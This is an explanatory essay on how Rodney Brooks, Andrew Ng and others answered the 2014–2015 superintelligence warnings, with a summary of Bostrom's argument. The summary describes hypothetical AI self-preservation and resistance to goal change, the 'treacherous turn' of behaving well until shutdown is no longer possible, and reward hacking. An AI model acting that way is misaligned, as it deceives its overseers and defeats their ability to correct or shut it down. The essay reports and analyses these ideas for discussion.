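# How robotics and machine-learning leaders dismissed fears of superintelligence, 2014–2015

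## The warnings of 2014 and early 2015

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would outperform the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates publicly warned that such a machine could one day endanger humanity. People who built robots and learning software answered that the fear was misplaced. The best known were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and the Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

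The debate mixed several questions. A skeptic might think superintelligent machines were centuries away, doubt that a machine could have intentions at all, or accept that machines with intentions could arrive sooner and still think it too early to do anything useful. Press coverage made these positions harder to distinguish. International Business Times, in *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, described Bostrom's book as one that "involves a robot uprising". But Bostrom (2014), in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, said that his concern "has nothing in particular to do with robotics" and that the danger lay in what a machine mind might do, with or without a body.

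### Nine months of warnings

The first warning appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. In *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used a new Hollywood film about machine intelligence to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Hawking and Russell's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are physicists at MIT.

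Their case in The Independent was short. No law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Machines with superhuman intelligence could improve their own design again and again, and the long-term effect of AI would then depend on whether anyone could control it. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet outside a few non-profit institutes almost nobody was doing serious research on the question. The authors had some stake in saying so. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted, all sat on the advisory board of one of the institutes they named, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

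Bostrom's book came out on 3 July, according to the Oxford Martin School's notice *Superintelligence* (2014). On 3 August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, Pasick (2014) also quoted a message from the same day in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

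Musk went further on 24 October, at the centenary celebration of MIT's aeronautics department. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported the phrase "biggest existential threat". The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* gives a fuller and slightly more tentative quotation, which begins with "If I were to guess" and ends with "probably". Musk then compared AI developers to the man in the stories who trusts his pentagram and holy water to hold the demon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported that he also wanted governments to start regulating the technology.

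Hawking gave his best-known warning when the BBC asked about the new software he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The news site Rappler dates the broadcast to 2 December and includes the sentence before it, in which Hawking called the primitive AI already in use very useful. According to Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), he reasoned that a full AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete.

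Gates joined in on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). A Reddit user had asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed his answer. He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, but a few decades later they would be strong enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". Design News (2015) reported that in the same session he also expected computers to become very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years.

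The warnings from these famous figures were not independent of one another. Gates was agreeing with Musk, Musk was recommending Bostrom, and Hawking gave the BBC a shorter version of what he and his co-authors had written in May. Musk's remark about demons also gave roboticists very little to check. Bostrom's book contains an argument that critics can examine and dispute, so the fair way to judge any reply is by how well it answers that argument.

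### Bostrom's argument

The argument starts from the claim that it is possible to build a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can, known as human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that blind evolution produced human intelligence at least once, so engineers who can look ahead should in principle manage it too. He adds that evolution sets only an upper bound on the difficulty, which may lie far above anything engineers can do. He roughly estimates that rerunning the relevant evolution on computers within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, and in his view another century of the usual growth in computing power would not close the gap. Deliberate design should be vastly more efficient than evolution, but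 he cannot say by how much, so the argument supports the possibility of human-level AI without indicating when it might arrive.

Next comes the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that machines able to improve their own design would quickly go far beyond human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good put it forward in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design better machines still. Bostrom turns the idea into a ratio:

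Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine's own work drives most of the improvement, so each gain in intelligence also increases optimisation power. Growth compounds if recalcitrance stays flat, but may stall if recalcitrance climbs because the easy improvements have run out.

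Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level. For example, a system might stay well below human ability for years because one insight was missing, then rise well above it once somebody found that insight. He therefore thought a slow rise to superintelligence, over decades or centuries, was improbable, and he took seriously the possibility of a rise over months, days or even hours. He admitted that a change of that size and speed has no precedent "outside myth and religion", and that his equation is only qualitative until someone says how to measure its terms. His expectation of low recalcitrance is the step in the argument that depends most on judgement. A reader who expects recalcitrance to rise steeply can accept the rest of the argument and still expect decades in which to correct mistakes.

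If a machine did pull far ahead of every rival, it might be strong enough to shape the future to its own goals, and a great deal would depend on what those goals were. Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. One natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if some moral facts would move any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

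On this view, a superintelligence could care about nothing except the digits of pi. It would be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare, because nobody knows how to write human welfare as code. The thesis is only about which goals are possible, and leaves open which ones developers would end up giving their machines.

The fourth step concerns instrumental goals, which are sought because they help achieve another goal, such as staying switched on to finish a task. Bostrom lists five that would serve almost any final goal: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His stock example is a powerful machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off and because it could use the atoms in their bodies.

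The journalist Kathleen Miles suggested an obvious fix, telling the machine to make only 100 paperclips a day for ten days. In Miles's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom answers that the machine would then try to maximise the probability that it had made exactly that number. It could keep counting them with ever larger instruments, and people could still interfere. The illustration assumes agency, meaning that the machine acts in pursuit of goals, but it doesn't require consciousness or malice. Russell later pressed this point against the sceptics.

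From these steps Bostrom concludes that people must solve the problem of control before they build the machine. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals, so there would probably be only one chance. Testing might not help, since a system that had bad goals and understood its situation would behave well while its makers could still shut it down. Bostrom calls the later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". It is also hard to state a safe goal. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, and a machine built to maximise a reward signal might take control of the signal. Milder versions of this are called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure that developers use to train or judge it without doing what they wanted. The general task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers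 or users intend is called alignment. It is one part of safety research, the technical work on keeping AI systems reliable, aligned and under human control.

Even if people should solve a problem early, they may not be able to make progress on it yet, and Bostrom saw this difficulty. His book opens with a fable in which a flock of sparrows sets off to find an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper. Two or three stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and find it exceedingly hard without an owl to practise on. Ng would later raise a similar objection. Bostrom, however, told Miles in August 2014 that "maybe six people" were working full time on the control problem and that it needed many more.

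Bostrom claims that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. He acknowledges that his argument has "loose ends", including the question of why society would let a reckless project continue until it was too late to stop.

### How soon, and how sure

Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. He thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive in the 21st century, though readers who knew the book only from headlines could easily take it for a forecast of imminent doom.

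Bostrom cited surveys in which several groups of experts estimated when human-level AI would arrive, defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and possibly unrepresentative. He also thought a 10% chance that nobody would have built such a machine by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. The most prominent of those warning about superintelligence therefore put more weight on late dates than the experts he cited. But he expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI sooner than they did. The experts gave only a 10% chance that it would follow within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty.

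When asked in September 2014 how long humanity had, Bostrom replied, "Nobody knows." He wrote in the preface to his book that many of its points were "probably wrong", but he thought the usual view, that people could safely ignore the subject for now, was worse.

Saying only that superintelligence is fifty years off does not contradict Bostrom, who thought that quite possible. A critic would also have to argue either that the machines are too distant for any preparation to help or that there will be ample time to prepare once they are clearly approaching.

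### What AI could do in 2014

Most of the excitement came from deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data. Its main showcase was ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010, before deep learning, to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

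In 2014 some people were still slightly better than the best programs at recognising images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compares that year's winner, Google's GoogLeNet, with two human annotators who had studied the categories. One made errors on 5.1% of a sample of images, against 6.8% for the network. The other did much worse than the network, at 12.0% against 5.8%. In February 2015 a new network lowered the error rate to 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which describes the network, calls this the first published result to beat the human score, but adds that it does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Many of the categories were things like breeds of dog, where a program has an advantage over anyone who has not memorised all 120 of them.

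The other striking result came from games. In December 2013 a team at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following month, described a program that learned to play 1980s Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) combines a deep network with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, here the game's score. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the program chose joystick moves from the raw pixels on the screen, and nobody had to tell it which features of the picture mattered. The team trained the same design separately on each game, and it reached superhuman play in three of them, according to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021). The approach took much longer to succeed on some other games, and *Learning to Play* dates success across a set of 57 to 2020.

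Progress elsewhere looked more ordinary. IBM's Watson had beaten the two greatest champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Phones could answer simple spoken questions, and Bostrom dictated some fragments of his book to speech-recognition software. Programs for the board game Go played like very strong amateurs, and Bostrom guessed that they might need another decade to beat the world champion.

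Nearly all of these systems were narrow. Neither Watson nor the Atari program could do the other's task. No system had common sense or a real understanding of language, and robots had trouble with ordinary surroundings that a small child takes in at a glance. Bostrom quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who found it striking that AI could do most of what requires thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Large language models, which are deep-learning systems trained to predict text, were still to come. They became the basis of most AI in the 2020s. Bostrom treated neural networks as one promising method among several. His warning did not rest on the latest results, so a critic could not answer it just by listing what the latest systems failed to do. Such a list was still good evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive, and the people who built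 the systems were best placed to draw it up.

### The builders who disagreed

Brooks had spent three decades getting machines to move about in the real world. In the 1980s, at MIT, he argued that a robot should react directly to its sensors through layers of simple behaviours instead of planning each move from an internal model of its surroundings. He built insect-like walking robots to show that this worked, and later ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. In 1990 he co-founded iRobot, which sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner to households and bomb-disposal robots to the US military. By 2014 he was at a second company, Rethink Robotics, whose two-armed robot Baxter did simple repetitive jobs in factories.

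Ng worked in machine learning, which he taught at Stanford. In 2011 he helped to found Google Brain, the project that brought deep learning into Google on a large scale. One of its early networks learned to recognise cats from unlabelled stills of YouTube videos. He also co-founded the online teaching company Coursera, where his course introduced many programmers to machine learning. In May 2014 he became chief scientist of Baidu, a Chinese search company that earned most of its money from advertising and wanted deep learning for search and speech recognition. His teams worked every day with the neural networks whose limits he described.

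Zuckerberg's authority came from running Facebook, not from research. He could decide what the company built and how soon it reached users. Facebook, which he had founded in 2004, earned its money from advertising and needed software to sort and rank what more than a billion people posted. At the end of 2013 he hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to set up an AI laboratory, and within months its researchers had a system that matched faces in photographs almost as well as people do.

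All three had a commercial interest in the public not fearing AI, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but does not refute them. The people issuing the warnings also had ties to the industry. Musk had invested in Vicarious, a start-up that, according to International Business Times, aimed for human-level intelligence in vision, language and motor control. Zuckerberg, who had Musk to dinner that November to talk him out of his fears, was an investor in the same company.

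## Rodney Brooks: machines with intentions are centuries away

Brooks answered the warnings in an essay on 10 November 2014, seventeen days after Musk's remark about demons. The date comes from *Some AI items* (2014), a blog post that links to the essay on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics. The robotics news site Robohub published the full text the next day as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014).

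Brooks told his readers to relax. He thought the alarm came from prominent people "in tech but not AI" who had misunderstood what recent progress meant and how far it was from a machine with intentions. He named none of them and did not mention Bostrom's book. He illustrated the fear with films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that people can't be trusted to run things and starts killing them. According to a magazine profile quoted in MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear*, he had been warning audiences that the world might instead have too few robots.

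### What a malevolent machine would need

Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a machine that set out to harm people would need intentions and a great deal of understanding. In his view, deep learning provides neither, faster computers will not add them, and the science that might do so is very hard.

Brooks began with what deep learning can do, which is to sort inputs into classes and fit curves to data over time. A trained network can tell whether a picture shows a cat, or use a rising sensor temperature to predict that something inside a jet engine is about to fail. But it doesn't understand what makes a cat a cat, or that cats are much more like dogs than salamanders. It can't explain how it reached an answer, what follows from that answer, when it applies, or what would be different if it were false. Deep learning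 also doesn't give a machine "intent" or any overall goals. Brooks argued that an evil machine would need all of this, as well as an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour. He tied intent closely to malice, although Bostrom's paperclip machine has a goal but no malice.

Brooks's best evidence was his own product, the Roomba. He thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world, since most robots either repeated the same motions or had a human operator controlling them from second to second. A Roomba comes out on a schedule, gets around furniture that somebody has moved, and avoids falling down the stairs. Sensors in its suction system pick up the sound of dirt, and it circles over the spot until the noise drops below a set level. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, while dogs and even sheep have some expectations about people. It has no representation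 of being in a house, or of any connection between the dirt and the people who live there.

Brooks rated Baxter, his factory robot, as a little less intentional but more dexterous and more aware of people. It repeats whatever task a person has trained it to do. If it drops a part, it stops moving its arm towards the box, and if it bumps into somebody, it halts and backs away. But its software doesn't represent the person in its way and the person who trained it as the same kind of thing.

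Brooks said that nobody was really trying to connect a Roomba or a Baxter to something like Watson's store of facts, because the technical difficulties were enormous and poorly understood and the benefits unknown. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how the symbols inside a machine get their meaning. A program can store the sentence "dogs have four legs" without anything that connects the word "dog" to actual dogs, and adding more sentences only connects the word to other words.

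Two large projects had tried to write common sense down. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades collecting millions of carefully written logical statements about the world. Pushpinder Singh at MIT set up Open Mind Common Sense, a website where ordinary people typed in simple facts, and developed ways to extract millions of relationships from their entries. Brooks called Cyc heroic and said both collections had helped many research projects. But Cyc had not produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world, and researchers were still struggling to make major advances with either collection.

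Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had made computers vastly faster, but Brooks thought it unlikely that extra computation would "magically" produce a machine that had intentions and understood the world. He compared the problem with flight. People had had winged aircraft for more than a century, but researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT had only very recently got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Faster computers helped, but the advance came from working out the mathematics of stalling, the loss of lift as a wing slows and tilts.

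Brooks also doubted that a brain is a kind of computer. In the 1930s Alan Turing modelled abstract computation on clerks who did calculations by hand, and in the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used very simplified neurons to show how hardware might compute. Brains were then the metaphor for computers, but Brooks wrote that people had since reversed the metaphor and started spending huge sums on simulating whole brains. He first wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain produce all of the worm's behaviour. After that, he might begin to believe that a simulated human cerebral cortex had some chance of success within 50 years, and only with extreme luck.

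Brooks ended by arguing that, to succeed, a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools that could "out manipulate people", and a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them. He said each of these required much harder innovations than landing on a branch, and that the work would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries".

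Brooks's one dated forecast was that, if people were "spectacularly lucky", the next 30 years (to 2044) would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and that robots using it would be useful tools that probably had no serious awareness of people. He didn't say how anyone would measure a lizard's intentionality. In a later video quoted by The Robot Report, he said that existing systems did not have even the intentionality of an insect.

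The essay is hard to fault as an account of the machines of 2014. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, praised it for dispelling myths about the state of the art. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) also calls his point about computing power entirely correct. But MIRI thought the point counted against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by about 2029 based on exponential trends, and did little to weaken Bostrom's argument.

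Brooks's argument for "centuries" is much weaker than his argument for "not yet." He didn't estimate how long each requirement would take, and he relied on a comparison with flight that can also work against him. Aircraft carried passengers and dropped bombs long before anybody could land one on a branch, so a machine may matter a great deal even if it lacks an ability that birds have. Brooks would probably answer that outwitting people requires most human abilities. That may be true, but he asserts it in the essay without much argument. He also admitted that there had been little demand for solving the grounding problem. If so, progress was slow partly because of a lack of effort, and companies could invest more effort once they saw a use for the result.

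### Ninety-five predictions

Shortly before telling everyone to relax, Brooks wrote that even the time scale of AI was "a completely open question". As evidence, he cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. He wrote that experts had done no better than non-experts, and that predictions tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".

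The report, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), started from 257 predictions about AI that researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range. Experts made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made 33. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern.

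Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found that it did not hold up. Of 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 had predicted a date within five years of their own expected death.

Brooks got the main findings right but overstated some of them. He wrote of a "strong bias" towards 15 to 25 years, whereas Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster among experts weak evidence of such a preference. He said that most predictions so far had been "outright wrong". That was true of those whose dates had passed, but most of the 95 were not yet due. He also placed both authors at MIRI, presenting their report as a "more sober" one from a worried organisation. Only Sotala worked there. Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Bostrom cited the same study near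 the start of *Superintelligence*, so the other side already accepted the work Brooks was quoting.

The larger problem is that Brooks said everyone was guessing, then confidently put human-level AI too far away to worry about. Sotala found this curious, in a comment that MIRI quotes, and concluded that "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction". The published study also ends with a call for much greater uncertainty about any AI date.

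Brooks has a partial defence. If forecasters have repeatedly expected AI too soon, it makes sense to move one's own estimate later, as Bostrom did, but that adjustment doesn't justify an estimate of centuries. Only seven of the 95 predictions were for dates after 2100, and three of those came from experts. MIRI added that reversing an unreliable forecast does not make it reliable. A well-informed person in 1850 could have doubted that anyone would build a heavier-than-air flying machine within 60 years, but had no good grounds for saying it was centuries away. MIRI granted that the right comparison might be with somebody in 1750.

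Armstrong and Sotala attribute experts' poor predictions to a lack of feedback. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the arrival of human-level AI does. Decades of building robots therefore teach someone rather little about when human-level AI will arrive. This weakens Brooks's position, since he had dismissed the people giving the warnings partly because they did not work in AI.

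The study also separates technologies that need a lot of work and money from those that need new ideas. People can estimate fairly well how long the first kind will take, but they can hardly ever predict when an insight will come. Mathematicians, for example, seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2012. Brooks argued that AI needed new ideas. If he was right, he had strong reason to reject forecasts based on Moore's law, but equally strong reason not to predict "centuries" instead.

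Brooks's practical advice depends on his certainty about the timeline. He called worrying about AI that would be intentionally evil "an immense waste of time", which follows if such a machine is certainly hundreds of years away, but not if nobody knows how far away it is. In his 2014 essay, he treats safety research as unnecessary rather than arguing that it would fail if people started it too early.

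### How people received it

Early readers mostly welcomed the essay as a correction or thought it only partly right. Wei (2014), in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, quoted it the day after it appeared and took his headline from the study of predictions, not from Brooks's own estimate. A writer at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, judged Brooks "perhaps more right" than Musk but "still wrong". The writer agreed that nobody was close to building an intelligent machine, but argued that both men were avoiding the harm that existing machines could do. Brooks's own company was selling a robot that could put low-paid people out of work, and armed drones already existed.

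Reaction was mixed on the web forum LessWrong, where many readers shared Bostrom's concerns. In the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter found Brooks a little glib but agreed with most of what he said, and thought safety research "probably mostly premature". Another also expected AI to be far off but would not endorse his call to relax, because an early start would improve the chances of success. A third accepted that nobody was likely to build an intentionally evil machine, but replied that the hard problem was a machine that did not care about people.

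MIRI made the same complaint in January 2015, saying Brooks had answered a claim about wicked robots that Bostrom had never made. It also argued for starting safety work early even on Brooks's timetable, because learning that human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if a safe version would take 250. That argument needs evidence that safety takes longer, and MIRI offered only the general observation that safety tends to lag behind capability in existing computer-controlled systems. Still, the argument shows that a long delay is not enough by itself to dismiss the concern.

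### Performance and competence

Brooks made a stronger case in 2015, when the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In his answer, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), he argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything that a person with that skill could do. He called the one thing "performance" and the wider ability "competence".

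Chess was his clearest example. By then, programs on ordinary laptops had higher ratings than any human had ever achieved. They searched enormous numbers of possible moves and scored the positions. Such a program can show that a move leaves the opponent with worse options, but it can't explain why that type of move is good, so people can learn from it only by using it as a sparring partner. Brooks held that improving its play would bring it no closer to competence at chess.

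He made the same point about a network that had correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. He admitted that five years earlier, specialists would not have predicted such a good result by 2014. But the network could only give each pixel a probability of belonging to the baby. It did not represent how a baby's parts fit together, so it might also label a collage of eyes and feet "baby". It would also be useless for telling a robot where to hold the bottle.

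Brooks blamed part of the confusion on words such as "think" and "intelligence", which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words because people pack many different meanings into them. Brooks compared inferring a coming machine takeover from the progress of 2014 to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting a warp drive.

This is a good objection to a common mistake, but refuting one bad argument that human-level AI is near doesn't show that it is far away. Brooks came close to saying this in the same piece. Of researchers' efforts to improve deep learning's handling of spatial structure, he wrote that "we really have no idea how hard it will be". Deep learning had grown out of backpropagation, a thirty-year-old method of training neural networks. Brooks noted that many researchers had been wrong to feel sure that backpropagation had no future.

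Brooks (2017) expanded the argument two years later in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which he published on his blog on 7 September. MIT Technology Review ran a shorter version on 6 October. The essay lists seven mistakes in predicting AI: overestimating a technology in the short run while underestimating it in the long run, imagining future technology as magic, confusing performance with competence, misreading "suitcase words" that carry many meanings, trusting exponential trends, borrowing plots from Hollywood, and expecting new technology to spread quickly.

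Brooks now used a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park to illustrate performance and competence. A person who can describe the picture can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether anybody can eat one and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could not answer such questions. Today's chatbots that read images answer them easily, so the example has dated, but it is still risky to assume that a machine with one human ability also has the others that a person would have.

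Brooks's remarks on exponential trends also apply beyond computers. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because people could already carry all the music they owned. Brooks described the success of deep learning as an isolated event that nobody had foreseen. More such events might follow, but no law determines how often. This weakens confident predictions of rapid progress, and it doesn't support confident predictions of slow progress either.

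Of Brooks's criticisms, the charge of magic was aimed most directly at people like Bostrom. Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not have explained it, so he would not have known its limits, and might have supposed that it never needed charging or could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people made the same mistake about human-level AI. Whenever he doubted the danger, they told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. Brooks called this "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument", since nobody knew how to build such a machine or whether one could exist.

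Brooks was right to object to claims of unlimited powers. But if the properties of a future machine are "completely unknown", as he wrote, we can't know that it would be harmless. Bostrom had also given reasons for each step of his argument. Brooks was quoting the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose best-known laws include a warning that an elderly and distinguished scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Brooks said he should probably be wary of that warning himself.

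By 2017 Brooks was also addressing something closer to Bostrom's actual claim. The magazine version, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), lists an AI with "values different from ours" that might try to destroy humanity among the things that are "not going to happen". That AI is much closer to the paperclip machine than to the murderous computers of 1968. Brooks answered that film plots change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is. He expected very intelligent machines to arrive gradually, in a world that had already had to deal with less intelligent ones. He was disputing the speed of Bostrom's intelligence explosion, and his objection would carry weight even if the machines were only decades away.

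Brooks had earlier written of centuries, but in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an essay from the same series, he ruled out AI with any internal understanding of benevolence or malevolence only for "the next few decades". He objected to "scare mongering", especially the claim that people must take precautions now, and to regulation against imagined dangers. He thought the malevolence to worry about was that of people using AI. As evidence, he described the six robots that iRobot sent to Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The robots opened doors, photographed dials and measured radiation in places too dangerous for people. They could build maps and get up after a fall, but human operators decided where they should go. Brooks contrasted them with the humanoids that companies showed on stage, which a hidden team usually controlled.

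The essay ends with a story that Patrick Winston, who had taught MIT's introductory AI course with Brooks, used to tell students about a pet raccoon. The raccoon was clever at opening its cage, Winston said, but he had never expected it to build a copy of itself. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks seriously asked whether humans might not be intelligent enough to build a machine as intelligent as themselves. This is a reasonable worry about designing such a machine, but Bostrom's point about blind evolution suggests that building one may not require understanding intelligence.

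### The debate in Palm Springs

In March 2018 Brooks debated Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster who had become a prominent voice of caution, at a private conference that Amazon and its founder Jeff Bezos held in Palm Springs, California. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, described the exchange from a recording. Harris warned that the world was in an AI arms race, which might leave researchers too little time to build superintelligence safely. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, and implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. Harris said that he would take this personally "if it actually made sense".

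After the moderator ended the argument and asked for questions, Brooks urged Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to come on stage. Etzioni spent three minutes telling Harris that existing systems were too limited for the worry about superintelligence to make sense.

Brooks had a point about testing, since nobody in 2018 could run an experiment on a superintelligence. But Harris's claim was partly about how companies and governments behave when they compete, which people can observe. A forecast of "centuries" is harder to test, because nobody who hears it will live long enough to check it. Brooks seems to have recognized that predictions should be testable. He had published a list of dated predictions about technology on 1 January 2018 (Brooks 2018), and he was still scoring them in public eight years later.

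His reasons changed little. He told the interviewer Martin Ford that nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect, so he was not afraid of superintelligence "showing up anytime soon". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that in January 2025 Brooks still did not think AI was about to end coding as a job or replace scientists. He still used the seven mistakes to explain why so many other people thought it was.

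## Andrew Ng: nothing useful can be done about it yet

Brooks told people to relax because dangerous machines were centuries away. Ng also thought they were far off, but in his best-known reply he added that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. He compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison in several wordings over at least two years, and gave proper arguments for only some of its implications.

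### The comparison and its versions

Ng had set out most of his view before he brought up Mars, in an interview published on 2 February, five days after Gates's remarks (Garling, 2015, *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*). Asked by email whether AI was a potential threat, Ng wrote that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown because intelligence is very different from sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences. He said software was becoming more intelligent, but that did not mean it was about to become sentient. He called the hype "an unnecessary distraction" from the threat to jobs, including those of 3.5 million American truck drivers.

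Mars came up later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion that Robohub listed on 27 February. In the text, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software his field was writing to software that turns evil. The interviewer asked him to project progress in AI and computing speed forward 40 years and say whether he foresaw sentient AI by then.

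Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and cited machine translation as evidence. English-to-Chinese translation systems had processed nearly all the world's parallel texts, far more language than anyone could read in a lifetime. They were still much worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in a very different way. The interviewer told readers that Ng "didn't actually answer the question". That was fair, since he had explained why human-level AI would be hard to build but not whether 40 years would be enough.

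Ng then explained why he didn't work on the risk by comparing it to overpopulation and pollution on Mars. In hundreds of years, he said, people might have colonised the planet and be dying from both. Somebody could ask how he could fail to care about them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". AI might turn evil in hundreds or even thousands of years, but that was so far away that he said, "I don't know how to productively work on that".

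In March 2015 Ng gave a keynote at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the abstract, published by insideHPC (2015), the talk would separate hype from reality, because people had linked deep learning to everything from world peace to "evil killer robots". In a version of the comparison from the same year, quoted in the blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), Ng begins by distinguishing intelligence from sentience and allows that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future".

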